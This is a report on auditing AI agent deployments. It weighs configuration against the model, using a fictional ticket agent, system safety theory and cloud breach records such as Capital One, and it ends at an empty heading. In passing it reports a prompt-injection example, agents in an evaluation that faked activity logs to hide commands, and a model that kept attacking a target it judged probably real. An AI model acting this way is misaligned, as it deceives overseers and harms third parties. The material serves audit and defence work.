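# Auditing AI agent deployments: configuration as a unit of safety assurance

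## What an agent deployment consists of and what an audit of it examines

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses tool calls and acts on their results. Some agents write software by running commands on a computer. Others send and delete mail, fill in web forms or sign payments. The harm an agent can do depends partly on its model, the trained network that produces the agent's words and actions, and partly on how somebody set the agent up. For example, one company may let an agent read a calendar, while another gives an agent with the same model access to its servers.

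An agent's configuration covers every setting that a vendor or an operator (the organisation running the agent) can change without retraining the model, such as tools, permissions, credentials, approvals, isolation and logging. A deployment is one model, with the software around it and one configuration, running in one environment for one purpose. An audit checks all of these together against stated criteria. Most policy discussion focuses on the model. *Trustworthy agents in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) calls this understandable because core capabilities come from the model, but adds that a permissive tool or an exposed environment can leave even a well-trained model open to attack.

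### An example: the ticket agent

Imagine a small software company that runs an agent to deal with bug reports. The agent reads customer tickets, edits the company's code and runs its tests. An engineer set it up in an afternoon and left five things as follows:

- The agent has an unrestricted shell grant, so it can run any command that the machine accepts.
- The tool that fetches tickets has no fixed version. At each start the agent loads whatever the tool's publisher released last.
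- The agent works under a cloud role, a named bundle of permissions in the company's cloud account, and this role can delete the live database.
- Outbound network access is open. The agent can send data to any address on the internet.
- Test runs need no approval from a person.

The company also has a test suite that begins every run by deleting a database and building a new one, and a forgotten settings file points the suite at the live database. This problem predates the agent, but the programmers never noticed it because they run the tests on their laptops with different settings, and their accounts cannot delete the live database. Security researchers call this a hazard, meaning a feature of the environment that makes an ordinary action harmful.

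The company is fictional, but the accident it risks has happened elsewhere. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) uses as its running example a case in which the software company Replit's coding agent deleted a customer's production database. Development work and the live site shared that database.

### How an action reaches the world

A customer reports that a discount code fails at checkout. The model receives the ticket text with some instructions and returns more text, which may include a tool call, a structured request to run the test suite, for example. Nothing outside the model has changed yet. The model's developer determined through training how the model tends to respond to such a ticket. The operator influences this stage mostly by choosing the model. *SoK* (Dehghantanha, 2026), a survey of attacks on agents, treats the model as an untrusted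 code generator whose output something else must validate before it runs.

The harness is the software around the model that supplies instructions, runs its tool calls and applies limits. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) examines the source code of eleven harnesses, most of them for coding agents, and identifies the same seven subsystems in each: the loop that alternates between model and action, the connection to the model, the tools, memory, safety and permissions, coordination of several agents, and extensions. An auditor will care most about the safety subsystem, which decides what runs, what needs approval and what is off limits. This subsystem varies greatly between harnesses. In Mini-SWE-Agent, a research harness of about a hundred lines, it consists of caps on cost and steps. OpenAI's Codex combines policy rules, a second model that reviews requests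 for approval, and a sandbox (an enclosure that limits what a running program can touch) on three operating systems.

The harness vendor writes this software and chooses its default settings, which the operator can keep or change. The vendor is sometimes also the model developer, as with Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code, Google's Gemini CLI and Mistral's Vibe. Barbaste and colleagues also compared versions of eight harnesses one quarter apart and found that rules of behaviour were moving from the model's written instructions into configuration. This helps an auditor because the harness's code can enforce a setting that blocks a command, whereas a written instruction to be careful has an uncertain effect.

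The ticket agent's harness has no rule about test runs, so the call goes through to a tool. Tools are the services and programs an agent can use, and many of them come from third parties. An MCP server is a program that offers tools or data to agents through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard that Anthropic created and later gave to a foundation. The publisher writes the server, the operator installs it, and in some products the user also has some control. Claude's apps, for example, let users mark each action as always allowed, in need of approval, or blocked. Because the ticket tool has no fixed version, its publisher can change what the agent loads without the company's approval or knowledge.

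Tools also expose an agent to text written by strangers. Prompt injection occurs when someone plants instructions in material the agent reads and the agent follows them. Anyone who can file a ticket with the fictional company can attempt this. In Dehghantanha's example, a coding assistant clones a public project whose description contains a line telling the AI to download and execute a file.

The tool needs a credential (a password, key, token or role) to do anything in another system, and the credential determines what the caller may do there. A cloud administrator usually issues it, in a console that doesn't appear in the harness's settings. Sometimes nobody issues one, and the agent inherits access to whatever its user has already signed in to. Effective permission is what an agent can do once all settings, roles and inherited credentials combine, so an auditor who reads only one settings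 file can misjudge it. The ticket agent's effective permission includes deleting the company's most important database, although its harness settings contain no line about databases.

Finally, the action takes effect in the environment, which consists of the files, databases, networks and other systems the agent can reach. The operator is responsible for the environment, but much of it was built before the agent by people who weren't planning for one. Anthropic notes that the data and the stakes differ when the same agent runs on a laptop inside a company network rather than on a personal phone.

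Many parties therefore determine the settings that matter. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), an analysis of how governments might regulate AI in use, distinguishes the developer who trains a model, the deployer or integrator who serves it, the end user, and whoever fine-tunes it or builds the software around it. For the ticket agent, the list also includes the publisher of the ticket tool, the cloud administrator and the programmer who once wrote the settings file for the tests, and no one on it decided that an agent should be able to delete the live database.

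Writers on agents disagree about where one component ends and the next begins. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) grew out of confusion over two of the most common terms. Barbaste and colleagues define the harness as everything except the model, including the tools. Anthropic counts four components (model, harness, tools, environment) and limits the harness to instructions and guardrails. Liu (2026), in *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness*, a report from the United Nations University, places credential scope inside the harness and the task world outside it. Wei (2026), in *Architectural Design Decisions in AI Agent Harnesses*, uses the word only as a loose label. The disagreement matters when somebody certifies "the harness", because the definition determines whether the certificate covers the cloud role. Treating the credential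 as a separate component avoids this problem and is more accurate, because the same tool can do very different things with different credentials.

### One model under two roles

Changing only the ticket agent's cloud role can change how much damage it does. Under a broad role, the agent can delete any database in the company's account. It repairs the discount code and runs the tests, and the test suite deletes the live database containing every customer's orders. Under a narrow role, the agent can delete only databases set aside for testing. It makes the same repair and runs the same command, but the cloud provider refuses the deletion and the test run stops with an error. The model is the same in both cases and acts the same way up to the refusal. Engineers at Anthropic split the risk of a deployment into how likely a failure is and how much damage one could do. Narrowing the role reduces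 the damage but not the likelihood. A more attentive model might have reduced the likelihood by opening the settings file, seeing that the suite pointed to the live database, and stopping. The narrow role also doesn't make the agent safe in general. If the agent has an unrestricted shell and an open network, an instruction planted in a ticket could still lead it to send the company's source code to a stranger.

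The broad role is a misconfiguration, meaning a setting, chosen or left at its default, that gives more access or less protection than the agent's purpose requires. The same permission to delete databases would be correct for an agent whose job is to retire old ones.

### Evaluation, audit and assurance

An evaluation is a measurement. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, use the word for any activity that measures, characterises or analyses the properties of AI models, of AI systems or of the organisations that run them. One could feed two hundred invented tickets to a copy of the ticket agent and count the runs in which the database survives. The count has to come from the database. Engineers at Anthropic make the point with a flight-booking agent, which may announce that it has booked a flight when the outcome is whether a reservation exists. They add that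 anyone who evaluates "an agent" is evaluating a harness and a model together. (Confusingly, the software that runs such tests also goes by the name of harness. An evaluation harness wraps an agent in order to test it; an agent harness wraps a model in order to make it act.)

If the database is gone in three runs out of two hundred, that failure rate alone doesn't determine whether the deployment is acceptable. An audit is a check against stated criteria by someone answerable for the result. A criterion for the ticket agent might be that no credential within its reach can delete production data. The auditor must answer yes or no, and a "yes" can turn out to be wrong. Criteria may come from a law, a contract or a hardening baseline, which is a published list of recommended secure settings for a product or class of system, each with a way to check it.

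*Auditing large language models* (Mökander, Schuett and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes compliance audits, which compare something with predefined standards or regulations, from risk audits, in which auditors ask open-ended questions about how a system works. A deployment needs some of both, because written criteria won't cover a problem nobody knows about yet, such as a forgotten settings file.

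Assurance is the confidence that evaluations and audits together justify, and it comes in degrees. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels for companies that build the most capable models. At the lowest level, auditors typically spend a few weeks on one system, with access to several versions of the model and a limited amount of non-public information. The highest level requires continuous verification designed to catch a company that is actively deceiving its auditors, which Brundage and colleagues do not think is feasible yet. Assurance also goes out of date through drift, which is change in a deployment after it was checked, so that the audited state no longer holds. Enabling one new tool can be enough to cause drift, even if the model stays the same.

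Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, use "assurance" to mean an activity, as business accounting does. They describe an audit as a search for faults in a system's outcomes, mainly after deployment. Assurance also examines the process that led to those outcomes, covers the system's whole life and tries to improve the system. Brundage and colleagues would count much of this as auditing, so a claim that a product "has assurance" means little unless readers know what work was done on the product.

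### What each kind of audit looks at

Mökander and colleagues divide the auditing of language models into three layers. Governance audits examine the procedures, incentives and responsibilities within the organisation that develops a model. Model audits examine the model after its initial training but before anyone adapts it to a particular use. They cover at least its performance, robustness, information security and truthfulness. Application audits examine the products that others build on the model. They check first whether each product's intended function is legal and fits the model's intended use, and then how the product affects people over time.

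The audit layers inform one another. A model audit produces a list of limitations, and the application auditor checks whether the product's designers accounted for them. Logs from the application go back to the developer to guide changes to the model, and the governance auditor checks that the developer has a way to receive them. Mökander and colleagues would make governance and model audits obligatory for developers and use application audits more selectively.

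A deployment audit is a kind of application audit, but it needs more access than the 2023 scheme provides. Mökander and colleagues thought low access would usually suffice for application audits, meaning that the auditor submits inputs, studies outputs and reads public documents. That is reasonable for the application-level harms they had in mind, such as discrimination or toxic language, which appear in a product's outputs. It works badly for an agent with a cloud role, because an auditor who could only file tickets and read the replies would not learn about the role until the agent had used it to delete the database. The table compares the deployment audit with its two neighbours.

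| | Model audit | Deployment audit | Organisation audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object | The trained network, before anyone builds on it | One model, harness and configuration in one environment | A company's procedures, incentives and division of responsibility |
| Evidence the auditor needs | The model itself, its training data, test results | Settings, credentials, logs and a safe copy to test | Internal documents, premises, interviews with staff |
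| A question about the ticket agent | How often does the model run a destructive command without looking first? | Can anything within the agent's reach delete the live database? | Who may give an agent a cloud role, and who reviews the decision? |

A reassuring answer to one question does not guarantee a reassuring answer to another. Liu therefore lists the separation between approving a model and approving a system as its own oversight issue.

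Some of the evidence in the middle column may not exist. Wei studied 70 publicly available agent projects and found that moderate isolation was common but high-assurance audit features were rare. An auditor may therefore first have to ask the operator to turn on logging or build it.

Brundage and colleagues propose the broadest organisation audit. It would examine a developer as a whole, including its computing hardware and the models it uses only internally, because an audit of one safe product can miss a riskier one elsewhere in the company. But they limit the proposal to companies that develop frontier models and exclude those that only deploy or integrate them. The audit might well cover the developer of the ticket agent's model, but not the company running the agent. For such cases, Brundage and colleagues expect deployment-level and sector-specific assessments to complement audits of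 developers.

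## Arguments for and against auditing deployments instead of models

Some writers argue that a model can't be safe or unsafe on its own. If they are right, no audit of the model alone can establish safety.

### Why a model might have no safety of its own

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued this in a 2024 essay, *AI safety is not a model property*, in their newsletter AI as Normal Technology. Their main example is phishing, which is fraudulent email that lures people into giving up passwords or installing malicious software. A phishing email might mention an urgent deadline and ask the reader to open an attachment, as many honest emails do. The malicious part is the attachment or the linked page, and a person can ask a model to write the email without showing it either one. The model could therefore avoid helping with phishing only by refusing to write emails.

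Narayanan and Kapoor give other examples of misuse in which the request itself looks harmless. Most of a would-be bioterrorist's questions would concern ordinary laboratory work. A propagandist can request an accurate summary of news stories and add the misleading context afterwards. They conclude that defences against misuse belong mainly where attackers use a model's output, which for phishing means email scanners and lists of blocked addresses.

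Narayanan and Kapoor limit the argument mostly to misuse and think it applies less strongly to accidents and prompt injection. The argument also assumes that the model lacks the context it would need, which is not always true of agents. The ticket agent can open the settings file and see which database the tests will delete, and whether it does so depends largely on the model. The phishing example still supports the argument, because an abuser can deliberately withhold context from an agent.

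Cullen (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replied that some safety interventions make sense in the model and others in the system or its surroundings, and that blanket statements excluding either don't help. This is more useful than debating what safety is a property of, because an auditor needs to know where a change would prevent harm.

For accidents, the better argument comes from system safety, a branch of engineering that manages hazards across a whole system, including its people and procedures. *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (Leveson, 2004) describes an accident at a chemical reactor in England, where a computer controlled the flow of catalyst and cooling water into the reactor. The programmers had been told that if any fault occurred in the plant, the computer should leave every control as it was and sound an alarm. A sensor reported low oil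 in a gearbox just after catalyst had entered the reactor, when the computer had only begun to increase the cooling water. The computer sounded the alarm and left the controls as they were, so the flow of water stayed low. The reactor overheated and discharged its contents into the atmosphere.

Every component, including the software, had worked as specified. Leveson therefore separates reliability from safety. Reliability is the probability that a component's behaviour meets its specification over time and under given conditions, and engineers can measure it for a single valve. Safety emerges from how components interact, and Leveson considers statements about a valve's safety meaningless without information about the plant around it.

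She asks which constraints should have held and why nothing enforced them, rather than looking for the broken part. For the ticket agent, one constraint is that a test run must never change live data. On the programmers' laptops, the accounts had no permission to delete the live database, which enforced the constraint although nobody had planned it. When the company gave the same job to an agent with a broader role, nothing enforced the constraint any more.

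Roel Dobbe, of Delft University of Technology, applies these ideas to AI in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025), arguing that high reliability is neither sufficient nor necessary for safety. An accurate facial recognition system can reliably help a malicious user persecute people. A weather model can make wrong predictions without endangering aircraft, because airlines update the predictions with live measurements and train pilots for sudden changes. Dobbe concludes that "safe general-purpose AI" is a contradiction in terms.

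Examining models is still worthwhile when deployments are audited. Dobbe wants designers to set safety requirements for the whole system and then translate them into requirements for its components, so somebody has to check that the model meets its requirements. The model also chooses actions, which makes it more like the person running a plant than a valve. According to *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022), system safety requires any controller, human or automated, to have a goal that includes the safety constraints, the power to affect the process, a way to observe it, and an accurate picture of how it works. Leveson attributes many accidents to a mismatch between that picture and the process. In the ticket agent's case, the agent mistakes the live database for a disposable test database. The operator can remove the mismatch by separating the databases, and the developer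 can reduce it by training the model to check.

The system safety argument against inspecting components separately also applies to checking a deployment's settings one at a time. The ticket agent's test suite is harmless on a laptop, and its cloud role might never cause trouble if the agent ran no tests. An auditor has to trace what happens when the agent runs the tests with that role.

The theory also affects which repairs to prefer. In *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) rank redundancy and protection systems among the least effective and most expensive approaches to safety, and prefer eliminating the hazard. They cite the Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan, where a piece of metal that engineers had installed as an extra safety feature broke off in 1966 and blocked the coolant. By this reasoning, the fictional company should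 point its tests at a separate database before adding a second model to review every command.

### What an operator can change

Another argument for auditing deployments is that operators can more easily fix the problems an audit finds. *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (Goel, 2026) traces security risks to privileges that exceed what a task requires and that the agent uses through its tools. An operator can reduce those privileges or switch models, but with most commercial models it can't change the weights, the numbers set during training that determine how the model behaves. The company can therefore fix a problem with the cloud role on its own, but if the audit finds that the model is careless, it can only complain to the developer or buy a different model.

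Goel notes that the fixes have drawbacks. Human approvals slow an agent down and people tire of giving them, sandboxes can block legitimate work, and narrow access tokens complicate workflows. The analysis also assumes that agents are "benign but fallible", meaning that they make mistakes and fall for planted instructions but don't scheme against their operators. This assumption favours configuration, and whether it holds for a particular agent depends mostly on the agent's model.

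### What an audit of settings would miss

A defect in a model reaches every deployment of that model. Suppose ten thousand companies run agents on a model that sometimes executes destructive commands without checking first. Each company could narrow its agent's permissions, but some never will, whereas the developer can correct the behavior once for all of them. Similarly, a harness vendor's default settings reach every operator who doesn't change them. This is a reason to examine the components that many deployments share, and the model is often the most widely shared.

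Another argument for auditing models is that auditors can examine a few leading models closely, but deployments are far too numerous for that. Testing a model can also provide evidence about deployments that nobody has built yet. *AI as systems not just models* argues that developers adjust the software around a model to get the highest score they can, so a published capability score roughly equals the maximum over all the systems that one could build on the model. If that maximum is low for breaking into computers, for example, no deployment should do much better. This inference depends on how well the testers searched for the best system, and it doesn't extend to accidents, because a model's highest possible score on a coding test doesn't indicate how often an ordinary deployment will delete something by mistake.

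Settings also reveal little about a model's judgement. Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, review incidents in which agents broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests. In tests of Anthropic's Claude models, a configuration error left the test machines connected to the internet, although the agents' instructions described a simulation without internet access. One older model continued after recognising that its target was probably real, while a newer model reached the same conclusion and stopped. An auditor who read only the settings would have reported the same fault in both cases. These were separate incidents, not a controlled comparison, so differences between the targets may have affected how the models behaved.

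Deception is a worse problem because it can corrupt the evidence a deployment auditor relies on. Lu and Bengio report that agents in an OpenAI evaluation developed ways to make an activity log show one command when they had run another. About 7% of the agents that investigators examined had tested this on a small scale. An operator can respond by configuring the deployment to send copies of the agent's actions through a one-way channel to a monitor the agent can't reach. But an auditor needs to know something about the model to judge whether an ordinary log is enough.

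A chatbot with no credentials or network access can still give someone dangerous medical advice, and even a careful review of its permissions would not reveal the problem. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that studying models makes sense for harms like this that don't depend on tools. They also make an exception for content that is harmful however it is used, such as sexual images of children.

Replacing model audits with deployment audits would therefore be a mistake. There is still reason to do both, because even a careful model can make an error while using a role that allows it to delete everything.

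### Why the shares of risk don't add up

Lu and Bengio attribute five of the ten failure modes in their incidents to the system, two to the model and three to both. These counts don't show that configuration accounts for at least half of agent risk. Lu and Bengio caution that the levels mark where each failure mainly lies and don't exclude other causes, and a count of categories doesn't measure harm. Even with perfect data, the shares of risk due to the model and to the configuration would be ill defined, as an invented example shows.

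Suppose a company runs a careless model with open settings, and it causes 20 harms per 1,000 tasks. A careful model with the same settings would cause 2, and the careless model with tight settings would cause 1. Experiments that vary the settings or the model provide measured rates.

- Tightening the settings would avert 19 of the 20 harms, which is 95%.
- Changing the model would avert 18 of the 20, which is 90%.

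If these percentages are the shares of risk due to configuration and to the model, they sum to 185%. The sum exceeds 100% because it counts twice the harms that needed both a careless model and open settings. As long as neither change creates new harms, at least 17 of the 20 harms (19 + 18 − 20) are of this kind, and either change alone would prevent them.

Epidemiologists have known for decades that the shares of disease attributed to different causes can sum to more than 100%. Rothman and Greenland (2005), in *Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology*, give hypothetical rates of head and neck cancer. Among people who both smoke and drink, the rate is 12 cases per 100,000 person-years. It would be 3 if they didn't smoke and 4 if they didn't drink, so smoking accounts for 75% of their cases and alcohol for 67%. Such sums have no upper limit, because each case can have many causes. Krieger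 (2017), in *Health Equity and the Fallacy of Treating Causes of Population Health*, traces how a famous 1981 table of the causes of cancer deaths in the United States was misunderstood. Its best estimates happened to sum to 97%, and readers mistook them for parts of a whole. A 1985 version of the table listed the total as "200 or more".

The apparent share also depends on which factors vary. Rothman and Greenland describe yellow shanks, a trait that appears in certain strains of fowl when they eat yellow corn. A farmer who feeds yellow corn to several strains sees the trait in only one and concludes that it is genetic. Another farmer, who owns only the susceptible strain, feeds yellow corn to some birds and white corn to others, and concludes that diet causes the trait. People who study agents can make the same mistake. A company that runs one model under many configurations will attribute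 its accidents to configuration, while a laboratory that tests many models in one harness will attribute accidents to the model.

The company can make the shares sum to 100% by attributing harms to one cause first and only the remainder to the other, but the order is arbitrary. Starting with the settings gives them 19 of the 20 harms and the model at most 1, while starting with the model gives it 18 and the settings at most 2. *Disease Attribution to Multiple Exposures Using Aggregate Data* offers a more principled method, which gives weights to whole combinations of causes. In this example, it would attribute most of the harm to "careless model and open settings together", which is accurate, but the company couldn't tell from it what to fix.

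Another problem is that the share of harm attributed to configuration depends on how broadly configuration is defined. Levine (2006) points out in *What Does the Population Attributable Fraction Mean?* that one could attribute 100% of breast cancer to being over 15 years old. Similarly, if configuration includes whether an agent has any tools, 100% of the harm done through tools can be attributed to configuration.

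Levine recommends asking which intervention would bring about the reduction. Reducing obesity through diet and exercise would affect mortality differently from liposuction, so "the deaths due to obesity" has no clear meaning until someone names the method. "Tight settings" is just as vague, since it could mean a cloud role that can't delete live data or an approval prompt that a tired engineer clicks through forty times a day.

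A better question is which change would avert the most harm, how much time or money it would take, and who can make it. The answer differs for the company and the developer. For the company, a narrower role averts 19 harms and might take an afternoon to set up. After that, a better model can avert at most 1 more, which may not justify a higher bill unless that one harm is grave. But if 500 customers run the careless model with open settings, each on 1,000 tasks a month, a version as careful as the other model would avert 9,000 harms a month. The developer should therefore improve the model, even though the settings have the larger "share" at every one of those companies. Narayanan and Kapoor mention in passing the least-cost avoider principle, the legal idea that responsibility should fall on whoever can prevent a harm at the lowest cost. With agents, that may be a different party for each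 kind of harm.

### Is "misconfiguration" only hindsight?

A sceptic of deployment audits can object that people label a configuration wrong in hindsight. An agent can delete a database only if some setting allows it, so after a deletion an investigator will always find a setting that allowed it and can call that setting wrong.

Accident research partly supports the objection. Leveson discusses the 1995 crash of an American Airlines jet near Cali, Colombia. The pilot asked for clearance to approach via a radio beacon called Rozo, then typed R into the flight computer. R was the code for a different beacon, and the aircraft turned towards the mountains. These events are undisputed, but Leveson lists seven explanations that could link them. In one, the pilot is at fault for not verifying the new course. In others, the fault lies with the airline's training, the lack of an international standard,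 or a chart whose code for Rozo didn't match the computer's. Each fully explains the sequence, so the choice among them may depend on who is choosing. Hollnagel and Macleod, in *The imperfections of accident analysis*, likewise describe finding a cause as a psychological or social process that is never completely free of bias. When an agent is involved in a failure, the vendor would usually rather blame the customer's settings and the customer would rather blame the AI, as in the dispute over an outage at Amazon Web Services.

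Leveson also explains why investigators blame operator error for 70 to 80% of accidents. Workers almost never follow written procedures exactly, so an investigator who looks for a deviation will find one. A long hardening baseline makes it similarly tempting to blame an incident on a deviation, since few deployments will match every line.

But a setting can be a real cause. Rothman and Greenland define a cause as an earlier condition without which the event would not have happened when it did, with other conditions fixed. The ticket agent's broad role meets this definition. The role couldn't destroy the database by itself, because the accident also required the test suite and the forgotten settings file. The database could also have been lost in some other way. *Assessing causality in epidemiology* traces this idea of a cause to Mackie, who described it as an indispensable part of a set of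 conditions that is sufficient for the result, though other sets could also produce it.

Calling a setting a misconfiguration means judging that it gave more access than the purpose needed. That judgement is hindsight only if nobody could have made it before the accident. An agent that repairs and tests code has to delete test databases but has no reason to delete live ones, and an auditor could have written that down when the engineer set it up. *Hazardous states and accidents* argues more generally that failing to maintain a safety constraint is already a problem, even if luck prevents an accident. Aviation safety boards, for example, issue reports on flights that land safely with less than 30 minutes of fuel.

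The ticket agent's open network access is harder to judge. The agent may need the internet to download code packages, and the company might reasonably decide that a list of permitted addresses is too much trouble to maintain. If a thief later uses the open connection to steal source code, the decision will look foolish, even though the information available beforehand didn't show whether it was wrong. An auditor can guard against this hindsight bias by recording the agent's purpose and the access it needs before reading about any accident.

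Examining deployments where nothing went wrong also helps. Suppose investigators find broad roles in 90% of deployments that had accidents and in 90% of those that didn't. Broad roles then don't explain why some companies had accidents and others didn't, though narrowing the roles might still prevent many of those accidents. Krieger quotes the epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose's point that the hardest cause to identify is one that is present everywhere, because it has no influence on who falls ill.

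The hindsight objection applies equally to models. Once the database is lost, it is as easy to say that the model should have checked the settings file as that the role was too broad. A developer who tests for that behaviour before release, against a criterion fixed in advance, has better grounds for calling a model careless than an investigator who judges it after the loss.

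## What breach records show about cloud misconfiguration

Companies have run systems on cloud servers for about twenty years, and the settings resemble an agent's. Somebody decides who can reach a server, which credentials it holds and what those credentials allow. When these decisions go wrong, courts, regulators and security firms often document the result, so there is a longer record of configuration failures for the cloud than for agents.

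### How a setting becomes a breach

The simplest case is a storage bucket that anyone can read. A bucket is a named folder in the cloud with its own internet address. A stranger who finds or guesses that address can download the contents, because the bucket is reachable and has no authentication to check who is asking.

In other cases, the stranger reaches a server that holds nothing of value, and the damage depends on the server's role. Suppose a company leaves a test server open to the internet with a default password. An attacker who logs in can use the server's role. If that role can read only the server's own files, the damage is limited to the test server, but if it can read every customer record, the company has a serious data breach, even though the customer database itself was set up correctly.

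### The Capital One breach

In 2019 Paige Thompson, a former Amazon engineer, copied the personal data of about 100 million people who had applied to the US bank Capital One for credit cards. The bank stored the data with Amazon Web Services (AWS). The U.S. Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2021) describes her method, and a jury convicted her of wire fraud and computer fraud in 2022.

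Thompson began by scanning AWS customers' internet-facing servers for misconfigured web application firewalls, which are programs that filter the traffic to a website. Some of these firewalls, including Capital One's, let outside commands reach the server, which then carried them out. A firewall rule blocking these commands would have stopped her there.

She then sent a command that returned the security credentials of a role. Cayosoft's *FBI charges former AWS engineer in Capital One breach* quotes the FBI's complaint, which says the role's name ended in "WAF-Role" (WAF stands for web application firewall). Security engineers generally believe that the credentials came from the AWS metadata service, an internal address where a server can request temporary credentials for its own role. In 2019 this service answered any simple request from the server, including one that an outsider had relayed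 through the firewall. Capital One could have prevented this by blocking the firewall program's access to that address.

Thompson used the credentials to request a list of the bank's storage buckets. The complaint, as quoted by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, mentions a list of more than 700 folders or buckets. If the role had lacked permission to list buckets, she would have had to guess their names.

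Finally, she copied data to a server at her home from the buckets the role could read. A firewall might need to store its own logs, but it has no obvious reason to read credit card applications. If the role had lacked permission to read them, AWS would have blocked the copying, even with the firewall misconfigured and the credentials stolen. The bank could also have restricted the role to requests from its own network, which would have blocked Thompson's computer.

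The data wasn't in a public bucket, as *What We Know about the Capital One Data Breach* (Rich, 2019) points out, so a check for public buckets would have missed the problem. An auditor who read only the bucket settings or only the firewall settings would also have missed it, because the danger came from the role that connected the two.

Prosecutors date the copying to March 22, 2019, but Capital One learned of it months later, after Thompson had sent a security professional links to the data. The research firm Securosis thought activity logs probably helped the bank reconstruct the attack very quickly. But the logs would have limited the theft only if somebody had set an alert for a firewall role that began reading customer files.

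Capital One was one of many victims. *United States of America v. Paige A. Thompson* (Forrest, 2025), an appeals court opinion on the sentence, states that Thompson obtained credentials from at least 200 organisations and stole data from at least 30. She downloaded data "if the credentials permitted". Narrow roles may have protected some of the other 170 or so, but the ratio of the two numbers doesn't measure how well narrow roles work. Both numbers are minimums, some organisations may have stored nothing she wanted, and she used some accounts to mine cryptocurrency at the customer's expense.

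Capital One's regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC, 2020), fined the bank $80 million for failing to assess risks properly before moving major operations to the cloud and for failing to correct the deficiencies in time. National Law Review's *Capital One Settles with Bank Regulator for $80M for Data Breach* adds that when internal auditors found problems, the board didn't hold managers accountable for addressing them.

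### How often attackers get in through a misconfiguration

The best-known statistic on this subject is a 2019 forecast by the consultancy Gartner that through 2025, 99% of cloud security failures would be the customer's fault. Gartner gave no count of failures to support it. "The customer's fault" also covers much more than misconfiguration. If an employee is tricked into giving away a password, for example, the failure is on the customer's side even if every setting was reasonable.

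Actual counts of misconfiguration are much lower. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* covers 22,624 confirmed breaches from November 2024 to October 2025, across all kinds of systems, not just the cloud. Verizon defines "misconfiguration" as putting a data store on the internet without appropriate access controls. It groups these cases with other errors, such as misdelivery, which means sending documents to the wrong person. Errors of all kinds caused 1,750 breaches, or about 8%. Misdelivery was the most common error and misconfiguration the second most common, so misconfiguration probably accounts for no more than about 4% of all breaches. Capital One's breach probably wouldn't count under this definition, since its buckets weren't open to the public.

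Verizon's most prominent figures are that 31% of breaches began with a software flaw and 13% with credential abuse. These percentages exclude breaches caused by errors or by insiders' deliberate misuse, so they can't be compared directly with the 8%. They convert to roughly 6,200 breaches that began with a software flaw and 2,600 that began with credential abuse, compared with 1,750 caused by errors of all kinds.

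Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report H1 2026* (2026) gives two more sets of figures, both for the second half of 2025. One covers break-ins to customers' systems on Google's platform. The other comes from investigations by Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, across the major cloud and online software platforms.

| | Misconfiguration | Credentials or identity | Software flaws | Denominator |
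|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verizon | Probably 4% at most | 13% | 31% | All 22,624 breaches for misconfiguration; about 20,000 for the other two |
| Google Cloud's platform | 21% | 27.2% (weak or absent credentials) | 44.5% | A subset of observed incidents, size undisclosed |
| Mandiant's cases | 7% | 83% (including phishing, stolen credentials and compromised suppliers) | 2% | Cloud investigations, number undisclosed |

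The two sets of Google figures probably differ so much because they cover different victims. Incidents on Google's platform include opportunistic attacks by people who install cryptocurrency miners on any server they can get into. Organisations that hire Mandiant have more often suffered targeted data theft, in which criminals phone help desks or steal access tokens from suppliers.

The definition of misconfiguration makes an even bigger difference. Google counts weak or absent credentials and exposed interfaces (4.9%) as separate categories, but a missing password or an exposed interface can be as much a misconfiguration as the ticket agent's broad role. Adding these two categories raises the share on Google's platform from 21% to about 53%. Two US government security agencies, the NSA and CISA, use a broader definition. Their 2023 list of the ten most common network misconfigurations includes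 poor patch management, meaning failure to install software updates. Counting every software flaw as a failure to patch would raise the share to almost 98%. That would be unfair to some victims, because attackers exploited one flaw within about 48 hours of its disclosure. Still, much the same incidents could support a figure of 21%, 53% or close to Gartner's 99%.

All these figures for cloud platforms also cover only how an attacker got in, not whether a role then gave the attacker too much access. Under Google's scheme, the Capital One breach would count as one misconfiguration because of the firewall. If Thompson had bought a stolen password for the same role, the breach would fall under credentials instead, although the excessive permission would have done just as much harm.

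The permissions attached to a credential matter in many breaches that nobody labels as misconfiguration. Recorded Future's *2025 Cloud Threat Hunting and Defense Landscape* (2026) reports that every intrusion it reviewed that got past the edge of a cloud environment involved valid accounts and credential abuse. Organisations are slow to correct excessive permissions. Verizon found that it took almost eight months to resolve half of the problems with weak passwords and excessive permissions in suppliers' cloud accounts. It took about a month to resolve half of the problems with missing or poorly configured multifactor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity. Verizon's explanation is that everyone understands an administrator account, but cloud permissions are so detailed that busy staff struggle to work out the minimum each user needs.

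### Counting exposed buckets

Breach records include only cases that somebody discovered. Verizon notes that security researchers find most open data stores, and nobody knows how often a thief has copied the data first. Researchers have therefore searched for exposed buckets, whether or not anyone has reported a breach.

*There's a Hole in that Bucket!* (Continella, Polino and colleagues, 2018) checked the access settings of 240,461 buckets on Amazon's S3 storage service. A bucket's name is part of its address, so a program can guess names and see which ones respond. The study found buckets that exposed data, as well as websites that loaded content from buckets anyone could overwrite, which could let an attacker change what visitors received.

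However, guessing bucket names introduces a bias. Cable, Gregory and colleagues (2021) argued in *Stratosphere* that earlier studies had underestimated the problem by trying mostly simple names. They used methods from password-guessing research to build a system that learns how people name buckets. With it, they found widespread exploitation and an increase in vulnerable configurations over the years.

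These studies measure exposure, which is not the same as misconfiguration or harm. Many companies make buckets public on purpose, for instance to hold the pictures on a website, so an auditor has to know what a public bucket is for before calling it misconfigured.

### Who is responsible for configuration errors

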